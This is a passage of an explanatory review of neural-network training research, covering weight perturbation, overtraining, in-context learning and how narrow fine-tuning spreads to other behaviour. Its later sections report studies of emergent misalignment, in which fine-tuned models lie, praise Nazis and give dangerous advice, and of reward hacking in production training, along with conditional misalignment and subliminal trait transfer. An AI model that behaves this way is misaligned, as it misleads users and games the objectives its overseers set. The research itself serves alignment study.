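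Zhang, Yang and Kasneci looked for a common pattern by repeatedly splitting the 50 highest-scoring changes into halves and comparing the main directions in each half. In all 25 cases, these directions overlapped more than random directions would, although the average change was reproducible in only 10. Dufour and colleagues found no clustering when they compared the selected directions in pairs. The two findings are compatible because a weak pattern spread over several directions could be undetectable in any one pair.

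### Why so many weights don't make guessing hopeless

A random change to a model with seven billion weights seems unlikely to help, because the model can change in seven billion independent directions. If the change has standard deviation σ in each of d weights, its total length is about σ√d, but its component along any particular direction, such as the gradient of a task's score, is typically only about σ. With seven billion weights, a random change therefore typically moves the model about 1/84,000 as far along the gradient as a step of the same length taken directly along it.

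The useful component of a random change does not shrink as the number of weights grows. But the rest of the change has to be harmless, so random changes can help only if the task's score barely depends on most of the other directions in weight space.

The intrinsic dimension of a fine-tuning task is the smallest number of directions training needs to reach nearly full performance. To measure it, researchers choose a few directions at random and train the weights only along those. Gan and Isola cite Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), who found that fine-tuning language models often succeeds along surprisingly few random directions. Gan and Isola also mention a 2026 experiment in which a model learned a form of mathematical reasoning by updating only 13 numbers. These results resemble what Belrose and Scherlis found in the digit classifier they studied, where changes along most directions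 had almost no effect on familiar inputs.

Low intrinsic dimension depends on the task as well as the model. It means that a useful change exists within a few directions and that gradient descent can find it. Changes in the remaining directions could still harm the model's other abilities.

### Longer pretraining and more fragile weights

Pretraining for longer usually makes a language model better at the tasks it can already do. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether it also makes the model a better starting point for fine-tuning. They took versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about one billion weights, from different stages of one pretraining run. They fine-tuned each version to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

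Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by about 2% on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Its overall performance fell to the level of a version pretrained on half as much text. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

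The result depended on the task and the model. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining continued to help with that task but made the model lose more of its other abilities. An OLMo model with seven billion weights showed no such decline after fine-tuning, even when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This doesn't show that size protects a model, because the larger model was trained on far fewer tokens per weight. The learning rate also fell during pretraining, so the OLMo-1B versions differed in more than the amount of text they were trained on.

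To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary web text. Noise of the same size did more damage the longer a model had trained.

At first, longer training helped overall, because the model improved faster than it became fragile. Beyond a certain point, the damage from noise grew faster than the improvement, so a model with more training was worse after the noise than one with less. This point came earlier when the noise was larger. With very small noise, it might not appear until a model had trained on much more text.

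Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern on tasks such as maths, code and question answering. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but sometimes kept the model from learning the new task well. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, the model eventually got worse at predicting ordinary text on four of the six tasks that Springer and colleagues tested. On two of the six, performance on the new task itself eventually declined.

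Their theoretical model shows how this can happen. A two-layer linear network learns patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength a removes a² from the error. If every weight then receives noise with variance γ², having learned the pattern also adds about 2dγ²a to the error, where d is the width of the network. Learning the pattern therefore lowers the noisy network's error only if a is greater than 2dγ². Learning patterns weaker than this, which come later in training, makes the network more accurate without noise but less accurate with it.

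Researchers in continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks, had already studied a related problem called loss of plasticity, in which a network can gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks. Dohare and colleagues described it in a 2024 paper. Springer and colleagues list several proposed causes, including growing weights, units that stop responding, and features that become less varied. Remedies include resetting some of the weights and adding penalties that limit how they change. Most of this work used reinforcement learning or small models and datasets. An overtrained model, by contrast, can still learn the new task fairly well but loses more of its earlier abilities.

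### Divergence without damage

Some studies use random changes to measure how far apart two training runs end up, rather than how much damage the changes do. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, slightly changed one of the two copies, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. They measured the barrier between the copies, which is how much the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. A high barrier means that the copies reached separate solutions.

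At the very start of training, changing a single weight in a small image classifier was enough to produce a barrier. The classifier became more stable as training went on, and by the halfway point only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, still produced one. Longer pretraining also made image models more stable during fine-tuning.

Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a version of BERT from three pretraining checkpoints, and on two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining produced the highest barriers. OLMo also became less stable with longer pretraining in some cases when fine-tuned on GSM8K. Kwok and colleagues suggest that these results may have the same cause as Springer and colleagues' results, but high barriers don't show that either copy is worse.

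Sensitivity can also rise and fall within a single pretraining run. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed the roughly 77 million weights of a language model by a nominal 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000 and continued training for 200 steps. The loss was almost the same as without the change, but the model's most likely next token differed in 35.7% of cases. The same change at step 4,000 had little effect.

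One of the tests was PIQA, which asks a model to choose between two solutions to an everyday problem. The change at step 2,000 altered 28 of 200 answers, but accuracy stayed at 56.0%. Since there are only two choices, 14 answers must have gone from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong. This is close to neutral variation in biology, and voting among varied models can make use of it even if no model is better than another.

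The most sensitive stages came at different times in different runs, but always before the least sensitive ones. Liu and colleagues' results therefore don't support a steady rise in sensitivity. They also don't contradict Springer and colleagues' results, because the small model trained for only 5,000 steps and the two studies measured different outcomes. The effect was much smaller in OLMo-1B, where about 2.3% of preferred tokens changed.

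### Whether useful neighbours and fragile weights conflict

Gan and Isola found that random changes often help large pretrained models, and Springer and colleagues found that the same kind of change does more harm after longer pretraining. Gan and Isola measured solution density, which is the share of changes that help with a chosen task, while Springer and colleagues measured how much a typical change worsens performance across ordinary text.

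For a score s that varies smoothly with the weights, a second-order approximation separates the two:

Δs ≈ ε · g + ½ εᵀHε

Here g is the gradient of the score, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Across random changes, the first term averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ‖g‖, so it raises the score as often as it lowers it. The second term averages ½σ² tr(H), where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If the score curves downwards in most directions, the second term lowers the score by about this much for almost every random change.

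Near the end of pretraining, the gradient of the overall loss is small, so curvature dominates the effect of a random change, and a typical change makes the model worse on ordinary text. The loss on a particular task can still have a large gradient, because pretraining balances many tasks instead of perfecting each one. A change can then improve performance on that task while making the model slightly worse overall.

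The two-weight model shows that usefulness and fragility can even increase together. The table compares its two versions, both with slope 1, after random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each weight.

| | Version (1, 1) | Version (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that raise the slope by at least 0.3 | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| Average rise in loss if slope 1 was already correct | 0.010 | 0.021 |

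The unbalanced version has more than three times the solution density if the new task needs a steeper slope, but it also loses about twice as much from a typical change if the old slope was right. Both effects depend on u² + v², which also determines how far the slope moves in a gradient step. A model that responds strongly to useful updates may therefore also respond strongly to harmful ones.

The findings are still in some tension, because fragility can affect the chosen task too. As the harm from curvature grows, fewer random changes will help enough to outweigh it. If Springer and colleagues' results extend to larger models, solution density should eventually fall as pretraining continues, unless the gradients of individual tasks grow fast enough to compensate.

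Gan and Isola's data can't settle this because they compared models of different sizes, not different stages of pretraining. The effect of size may also partly reflect overtraining. If the Qwen2.5 models all trained on similar amounts of text, the smallest had seen 64 times as many tokens per weight as the largest. Its low solution density could then be partly due to the fragility that Springer and colleagues describe, in which case the two sets of results would support each other. Researchers could separate the effect of size from that of training length by measuring solution density and the average drop in performance from noise at several stages of one long pretraining run.

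## Learning from the prompt without changing weights

The updates discussed so far all change a model's weights. A language model can also adapt while its weights stay fixed, by using examples or facts in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights still determine how the model uses the prompt, so pretraining has in effect stored a learning procedure in them.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this procedure with rules for made-up words. One prompt gives the endings -il for "small", -or for "big", -um for "one" and -nak for "many". It then shows three of the four combinations, such as "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to give the form for "big many wug". Applying the rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the most similar example gives "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have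 memorised them.

Of 17 models, eight clearly preferred the answer that follows the rule, six clearly preferred the copy, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule.

Pretraining favours such procedures because ordinary text often introduces a name or a convention and then relies on it. As in MAML, there are two levels of learning, but the inner level is a forward pass through the network instead of a gradient step. Because the pretraining loss has no separate term for this inner level, in-context learning is a form of implicit meta-learning.

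### Inferring the task

One account treats in-context learning as inference about which task the prompt comes from. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that each pretraining document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which shapes the whole text. To predict the next word well, a model must work out the concept from the words so far. For a finite set of tasks, its prediction is

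p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

with one term for each task. For example, the prompt might say that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then continue "Marie Curie was". Each example makes the task "give the nationality" more probable, so "Polish" becomes the likeliest answer.

A few examples can outweigh a strong prior belief. Suppose the right task starts with odds of 1 to 99, and each example is ten times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. After two examples the odds are about even, and after four they are about 100 to 1.

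Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions become optimal as the number of examples in the prompt grows, if each example provides enough evidence to outweigh the confusion caused by joining unrelated sentences. When the tasks are too similar to meet this condition, longer examples still reduce the error. The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly, that a simple statistical process generates the documents, and that the prompt's task is among the pretraining concepts. On this account, a prompt selects a task the model already knows.

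Small models trained on synthetic data were more accurate when examples were longer or there were more of them, as the theory predicted. But the theory does not explain why larger models did better than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models.

### Imitating gradient descent

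Another account is that the network fits a small model to the prompt's examples as it reads them. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can do this by gradient descent. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a compact version. Suppose a linear model starts with weights ω₀ and takes one gradient step on all the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) at once. Its prediction for a new input x is then

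ω₀x − η Σ (ω₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

Each term in the sum is the error on one example times the inner product of that example's input with the new input. Attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, can compute this sum because it also compares the current token with each earlier one and adds up the results. If ω₀ is 0, η is 0.1, and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the prediction for x = 3 is 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6.

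This account predicts that a prompt can teach any function that the small internal model can fit, including functions that never occurred in pretraining. But the exact result needs specially chosen weights and linear attention, a simpler form than most language models use. So it shows that a transformer can carry out gradient descent internally, but not that language models do. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a similar mechanism for classification.

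### A temporary change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues' main result is more general. They show that a prompt has exactly the same effect on the output as a small change to the weights. Let a be what attention outputs for the current token without the prompt, and a + δ what it outputs with the prompt. The next layer multiplies this by a matrix of weights W. One can then remove the prompt and add to W the matrix

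ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². The changed layer therefore computes (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ), the same result as with the prompt. ΔW has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row, and it does not change the layer's response to inputs perpendicular to a. It is also the smallest change that gives the same result. A gradient step on a single token changes such a layer by a rank-one matrix too, though usually one made from different vectors.

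The formula requires a to be non-zero and a fully connected layer to come directly after attention. Most transformers also have skip connections, which carry information past a layer and require an additional change to a vector of biases. With that change included, a ten-layer transformer's outputs with the changed weights matched its outputs with the prompt to about one part in a million.

The result holds for any weights, even random ones, so it explains little about why models learn anything useful from prompts. One can also write the successive changes as gradient descent, but Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that this is mostly algebra. Their better evidence comes from a transformer trained on linear regression, the task of fitting a linear function to examples. Reading examples and fine-tuning on them reduced its error in similar ways, and the corresponding weight changes pointed in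 similar directions.

ΔW also depends on the current token, so a prompt corresponds to many temporary changes rather than one fixed update. Dherin and colleagues approximated these changes with a single one fitted to as many as 100 inputs. The more inputs they used, the better it worked on new ones, but they tested it only on linear regression with a one-layer transformer.

### Data that produce the ability

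Early evidence about the origins of in-context learning came from small models. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained eight characters with their labels, followed by another character for the model to label. Labels stayed the same throughout training, so a model could memorise them. The test used new characters with arbitrary labels, so a model could label them correctly only by using the prompt.

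In-context learning appeared when the data was bursty, meaning that the same character tended to occur several times in a sequence. It also needed many characters, each of them rare. It became stronger when a character had several possible labels or had been drawn by different people, which makes memorising harder. These conditions usually weakened the model's memory for the training characters. The model could both learn in context and remember training characters when a few characters were very common and most were rare, like words in natural language.

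Recurrent networks, an older design, did not learn from the prompt on this data. But Xie and colleagues found that a recurrent network trained on their synthetic documents did learn from the prompt, so how much the architecture matters seems to depend on the data.

In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on very different kinds of data. They wrote 100 tasks, such as reversing a string of eight bits, in the "alphabet" of each model. For a genome model, they wrote the bits as two of the four DNA letters. As a control, they shuffled the outputs among the examples, so that most inputs had the wrong output.

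| Training data | Accuracy with correct examples | Accuracy with shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 30.0% | 16.1% |
| Genomes | 33.2% | 15.2% |
| Integer sequences | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| Images | 43.5% | 18.3% |
| Time series | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Proteins | 26.4% | 16.5% |
| Piano music | 17.3% | 16.3% |

A chess model, tested on shorter strings, did no better with correct examples than with shuffled ones. In-context learning therefore doesn't require language, but training on structured data doesn't always produce it. The chess and music models were small, and Breslow and colleagues note that writing the tasks differently might have worked better.

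Synthetic data can also produce in-context learning if the data is varied enough. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a model trained on self-play data that became richer during training improved on all six in-context tasks. One fixed kind of synthetic data produced almost no in-context learning, and another helped mainly with recalling pairs of items.

### Variety and memorisation

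In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) examined how the number of training tasks affects what a model learns. In one experiment, each sequence listed balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the model had to predict the next ball. It could memorise the urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it could estimate the urn's proportions from the balls drawn so far, which also works for new urns.

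Models memorised when there were few urns and learned the general method when there were many. With an intermediate number, they first generalised and later switched to memorising. The same pattern appeared in linear regression and classification. It resembles the overfitting in Kouvaris and colleagues' simulated evolution.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between fit and simplicity. Memorising predicts the training data better but becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows. With more training, the better fit eventually outweighs the preference for simplicity. A model based on this trade-off, with three adjustable parameters, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly. It also correctly predicted that the time until memorisation takes over grows faster than the number of tasks.

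This work partly reconciles the first two accounts of in-context learning. Both strategies are Bayesian inference, one over only the training tasks and the other over the whole family of tasks they came from. In linear regression, the general strategy amounts to fitting a new line to the prompt's examples, and an internal gradient-descent procedure could approximate that fit.

### Why the ability can fade

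Researchers found in 2023 that in-context learning can disappear during long training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reviews one explanation, which is that using the prompt is at first more accurate than memory for rare classes, but memory becomes more accurate once the model has seen enough examples of each class.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) traced the change inside a two-layer transformer trained on Omniglot. At first, the network found the matching character in the prompt and copied its label. Later, it used the label it had memorised for that character, but only if the label also appeared in the prompt.

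In-context learning and the use of memorised labels competed for the network's first layer but shared the second. When labels changed with every sequence, only in-context learning could work, and the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up using memorised labels. The use of memorised labels therefore helped in-context learning to appear before eventually displacing it.

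Singh and colleagues prevented in-context learning from fading by changing the data. When the matching character in the prompt was exactly the same drawing as the one in the question, in-context learning persisted in the small network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one.

Learning from the prompt does not always fade as training continues. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) varied how often the correct answers changed during training and how reliable the prompt's examples were. Models relied on their prompts when answers changed often and the examples were reliable, and on their weights when answers were stable. But with perfectly reliable labels, models trained on Omniglot kept using the prompt even when answers never changed.

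Models tended to start with whichever strategy was easier to learn. With Omniglot, copying a label from the prompt was easier than memorising 1,623 labels, so in-context learning came first. Reducing Omniglot to 100 characters made memorising easier and reversed this order. With sine waves, in-context learning came later because learning one typical wave was easier than fitting a curve to the prompt.

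### In-context learning during real pretraining

Large language models do not show the steady fading seen in some small ones. In OLMo-2-7B, whose intermediate versions are public, Yang and colleagues found that the ability to apply the rule for made-up words developed late. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens of pretraining, the word the question asked about, such as "many", began to influence the answer more than the ending in the closest example. Accuracy rose above chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and at about 3.6 trillion the model could write the correct word without a list of options. Of 16 pretraining runs, four ended clearly above chance on this test and one partly succeeded.

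Yang and colleagues also found that a small model did not improve after training on another billion tokens of text that defined terms and later used them, but did improve after training on synthetic documents that defined endings and then asked for new combinations. Suppressing the parts of the network that favoured copying did not produce the correct word either, so the model had to learn how to combine the endings.

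*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the ability to learn from the prompt can also disappear and return during training. In one test, the prompt gives arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4 instead of 8. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, although its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable.

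A single further training step barely changed the answers, and averaging five versions of the model reduced the swings without removing them. A version that failed with one dataset often did well with another. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that general and superficial methods compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data influences which kind the model uses.

### Prompts compared with fine-tuning

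*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset for 200–1,000 steps with putting the dataset in its prompt. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because the documents repeated many facts and long prompts reduced performance. The multiple-choice tests required conclusions that the data did not state directly.

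| Test | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name a fictional celebrity from a description, after learning the reverse | 3,600 examples | Almost perfect with the prompt, near zero after fine-tuning |
| Reverse a comparison between invented things | 100 comparisons, 10 examples of each | Prompt better, by a smaller margin |
| Draw a conclusion from two statements about invented things | 69 examples | Prompt much better, fine-tuning above chance |
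| Reason about 110 real categories disguised with invented words | 2,200 short documents | Prompt better on reversals and deductions, but barely better on categories with only one stated fact |

The fine-tuned model scored below chance on the four-option celebrity test. It always picked names it had learned to produce during fine-tuning, whatever the description. On the dataset of disguised categories, it got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts supported the same conclusions.

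The advantage of prompts over fine-tuning has limits. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made in-context learning much worse. On some tests, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the prompt than after fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues also taught the model an invented procedure similar to differentiation. In-context learning was generally better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but it hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. They tested only Gemini models.

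These results also limit the comparison between prompts and gradient descent. If reading a statement had the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model on it, in-context learning would fail at the same reversals, but it does not. Any gradient descent inside the network must therefore minimize something other than the next-word loss used in fine-tuning. For example, it could fit a small model of the relationships in the prompt.

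### Plasticity and inheritance

In-context learning resembles evolvability because earlier training has made useful adaptation quick and likely. But it does not fit the definition used here, because the weights are not updated. The model therefore starts each conversation without anything it learned in the previous one.

Ku and colleagues instead compare learning from the prompt to plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different phenotypes. Water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet and tail spine when they detect chemicals from predators, although their genes stay the same. In this comparison, pretraining corresponds to the evolution that produces plasticity, and the prompt corresponds to the chemical signal.

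Some models first use the prompt and later store the answers in their weights. Ku and colleagues also compare this shift to genetic assimilation, in which genes take over a trait that once needed an environmental trigger, as in the second stage of the Baldwin effect. They leave open whether in-context learning speeds up this storage, but Singh and colleagues' results show that the slower strategy helps in-context learning.

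What a model learns from a prompt can become permanent if someone trains it into the weights. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas did this by making a gradient step imitate the effect of a prompt. Lampinen and colleagues instead put the training data in a language model's prompt, had the model rephrase it and draw conclusions from it, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on this larger dataset almost solved the celebrity reversals and often did better than putting the original data in the prompt. It also helped the smaller model. Like SEAL's self-edits, these additions make an update more useful by improving its data.

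Models that learn better from prompts may also be better starting points for fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues chose two checkpoints from the same OLMo3-32B pretraining run, one that did well on their tests and one that did badly. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the stronger checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the weaker one scored 29.8%. The stronger checkpoint also did better than the one from the end of pretraining. The link needs testing across many more checkpoints, because this evidence comes from a single run and the tests also covered abilities other than in-context learning.

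## Why a narrow update changes unrelated behaviour

A single gene often affects several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. Breeders who select animals for longer front legs, for example, tend to get longer hind legs too, because many of the same genes influence both. The weights of a neural network also affect many behaviours. By the one-step formula, an update strengthens every behaviour whose gradient has a positive dot product with it, even if the training data contain no example of that behaviour. Earlier training shaped those gradients, so it largely determines what else a model learns from a narrow update.

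### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that teaching a language model one bad habit could make it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

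The journal version appeared in January 2026. According to Nature Asia, fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's share of misaligned answers on selected questions from 0% to about 20%, and the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model, the data and the questions. The table adds figures from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Different models graded the answers, so the rows can't be used to rank the tested models.

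| Model | Fine-tuning data | Questions | Misaligned answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 8 selected | 20% | Nadaf |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 48 chosen in advance | 6% | Nadaf |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | Worded to resemble coding tasks | 65% | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Risky financial advice | General | 40.7% | *Activation Steering* |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Bad advice on one subject | 83 groups | 27.7% | Nadaf |
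| Qwen2.5 14B | Insecure code | 8 selected | 1.8–5.2% | Nadaf |

Betley and colleagues used two comparison datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the user had a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment on the standard questions, which suggests the models learned from what the examples implied about the assistant as well as from the code.

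The educational comparison now looks less clear-cut. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions had a similar classroom framing, though GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. In Nadaf's smaller Qwen model, the same data caused at least as much misalignment as the insecure code.

Harmless training examples can also cause emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found some after training models on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art and music, but none after training on popular tastes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. Some of the effect may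 therefore come from fine-tuning on almost any narrow data.

Mixing good examples into the training data can hide the misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. With a prompt to format its answer as Python code, the figure was 22.3%. They call this conditional misalignment.

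### Personas learned in pretraining

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of author. Someone who knowingly hands over insecure code is more likely than average to give other harmful advice. Training on such code makes the model more likely to imitate such an author, including the author's other habits.

There is good evidence that models contain something like these personas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers split a network's internal activity into separate features. The feature that most effectively pushed the original model towards misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened similar features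 in four open models. Artificially activating single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of answers, and adjusting them in misaligned models nearly restored the original behaviour. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested whether this structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning begins. He ran the same answers through Qwen2.5 14B twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Across four unrelated subjects, the main directions of this difference overlapped by about 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions.

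Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that one can block broad misalignment while keeping the narrow behaviour.

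### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice and otherwise behave as before. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the bad behaviour extends to other subjects, and found the general one much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. This is probably because the narrow solution also requires the model to check that the subject is finance, which does nothing to lower the loss if all the training examples are about finance.

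Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach the narrow solution by training Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run was clearly better aligned than another while fitting the training data just as well. They tested only one model and one dataset, so other methods may still reach a narrower solution.

Nadaf applied the one-step formula directly, with B as the difference in log-probability between a misaligned and an aligned answer to an unrelated question. In 69% of the groups of questions, the first training step on insecure code raised B by more than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. But the extra rise was only about 7% of the effect the two steps had in common. A step on harmless chat pointed even more towards the misaligned answers, with a cosine similarity of 0.023 compared with 0.019 for insecure code. Almost any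 text seems to push the model towards misaligned answers at first, and the apparent intent behind the text adds a little.

Fine-tuning may also erase part of a model's safety training, so that pretrained behaviour returns. On two large sets of questions, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between how harmless a misaligned model's answers were and how harmless the pretrained model's answers were to the same questions. The model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning also predicted 20–50% of the variation in scores afterwards. Earlier training therefore influences where misalignment appears, but the narrow data matter too, because different datasets affect different questions.

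### Reward hacking in production training

Emergent misalignment can also arise in reinforcement learning. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models had learned to reward hack in the company's production training environments, meaning that they found ways to score highly without doing the task as intended. The models also became misaligned in other ways.

The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task by taking actions. This resembles the conditional misalignment in GPT-4o, except that here the models showed no misalignment on the tests most like the later, corrective training.

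### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, the training examples usually contain a visible fault, whereas subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) passes on traits through data that seem unrelated to them. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything else. A student model, copied from the same original model as the teacher, trains on 10,000 of these lists without seeing the instruction. In some cases, it then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than before.

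The effect is easier to study in digit classifiers. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained two small networks, a teacher and a student, from the same starting weights. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten. The student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with about 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on a digit or a label.

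### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that some transfer of this kind is unavoidable for a single small step. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's training moves its weights by a small amount Δ_T. The student then takes one gradient step to make its outputs on some inputs more like the teacher's. Let J be the matrix that describes how those outputs respond to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ_T, so with a squared-error loss the student moves by Δ_S ≈ ηJᵀJΔ_T. The inner product of the two movements is

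Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η‖JΔ_T‖²

Because a square cannot be negative, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction whatever the inputs are, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student copies. If the teacher's change was one gradient step, the student's step also lowers the teacher's loss or leaves it unchanged.

The two-weight model illustrates this if we add a third weight, w, and a second output with slope uw. The teacher starts at (u, v, w) = (1, 1, 1) and takes the same step towards slope 2 as before, which raises u and v to 1.1. Its main slope, uv, becomes 1.21, and its second slope becomes 1.1. A student that also starts at (1, 1, 1) takes one step with η = 0.1 to match only the teacher's second slope. This raises u to 1.01, so the student's main slope also rises to 1.01. A student that starts at (1, 1, −1) has the same main slope at first, but the step to match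 the second slope lowers both u and the main slope to 0.79, further from the teacher's main slope.

The guarantee requires the teacher and student to share starting weights, and it covers only small movements and one plain gradient step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the student need not keep following the teacher in later steps. A teacher that has moved further from the starting weights gives the student a clearer signal at first, but the student may then recover a smaller share of the change. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to several steps and show that the number of extra outputs limits how much can pass through them.

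Kitkana and Arora tested the mechanism over a whole training run. The gradient for matching the extra outputs aligned with the gradient for classifying digits on 78% of steps, though their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the shared part from the update on those steps, the student learned to match the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This is strong evidence that many small alignments between gradients can add up to a large change in behaviour.

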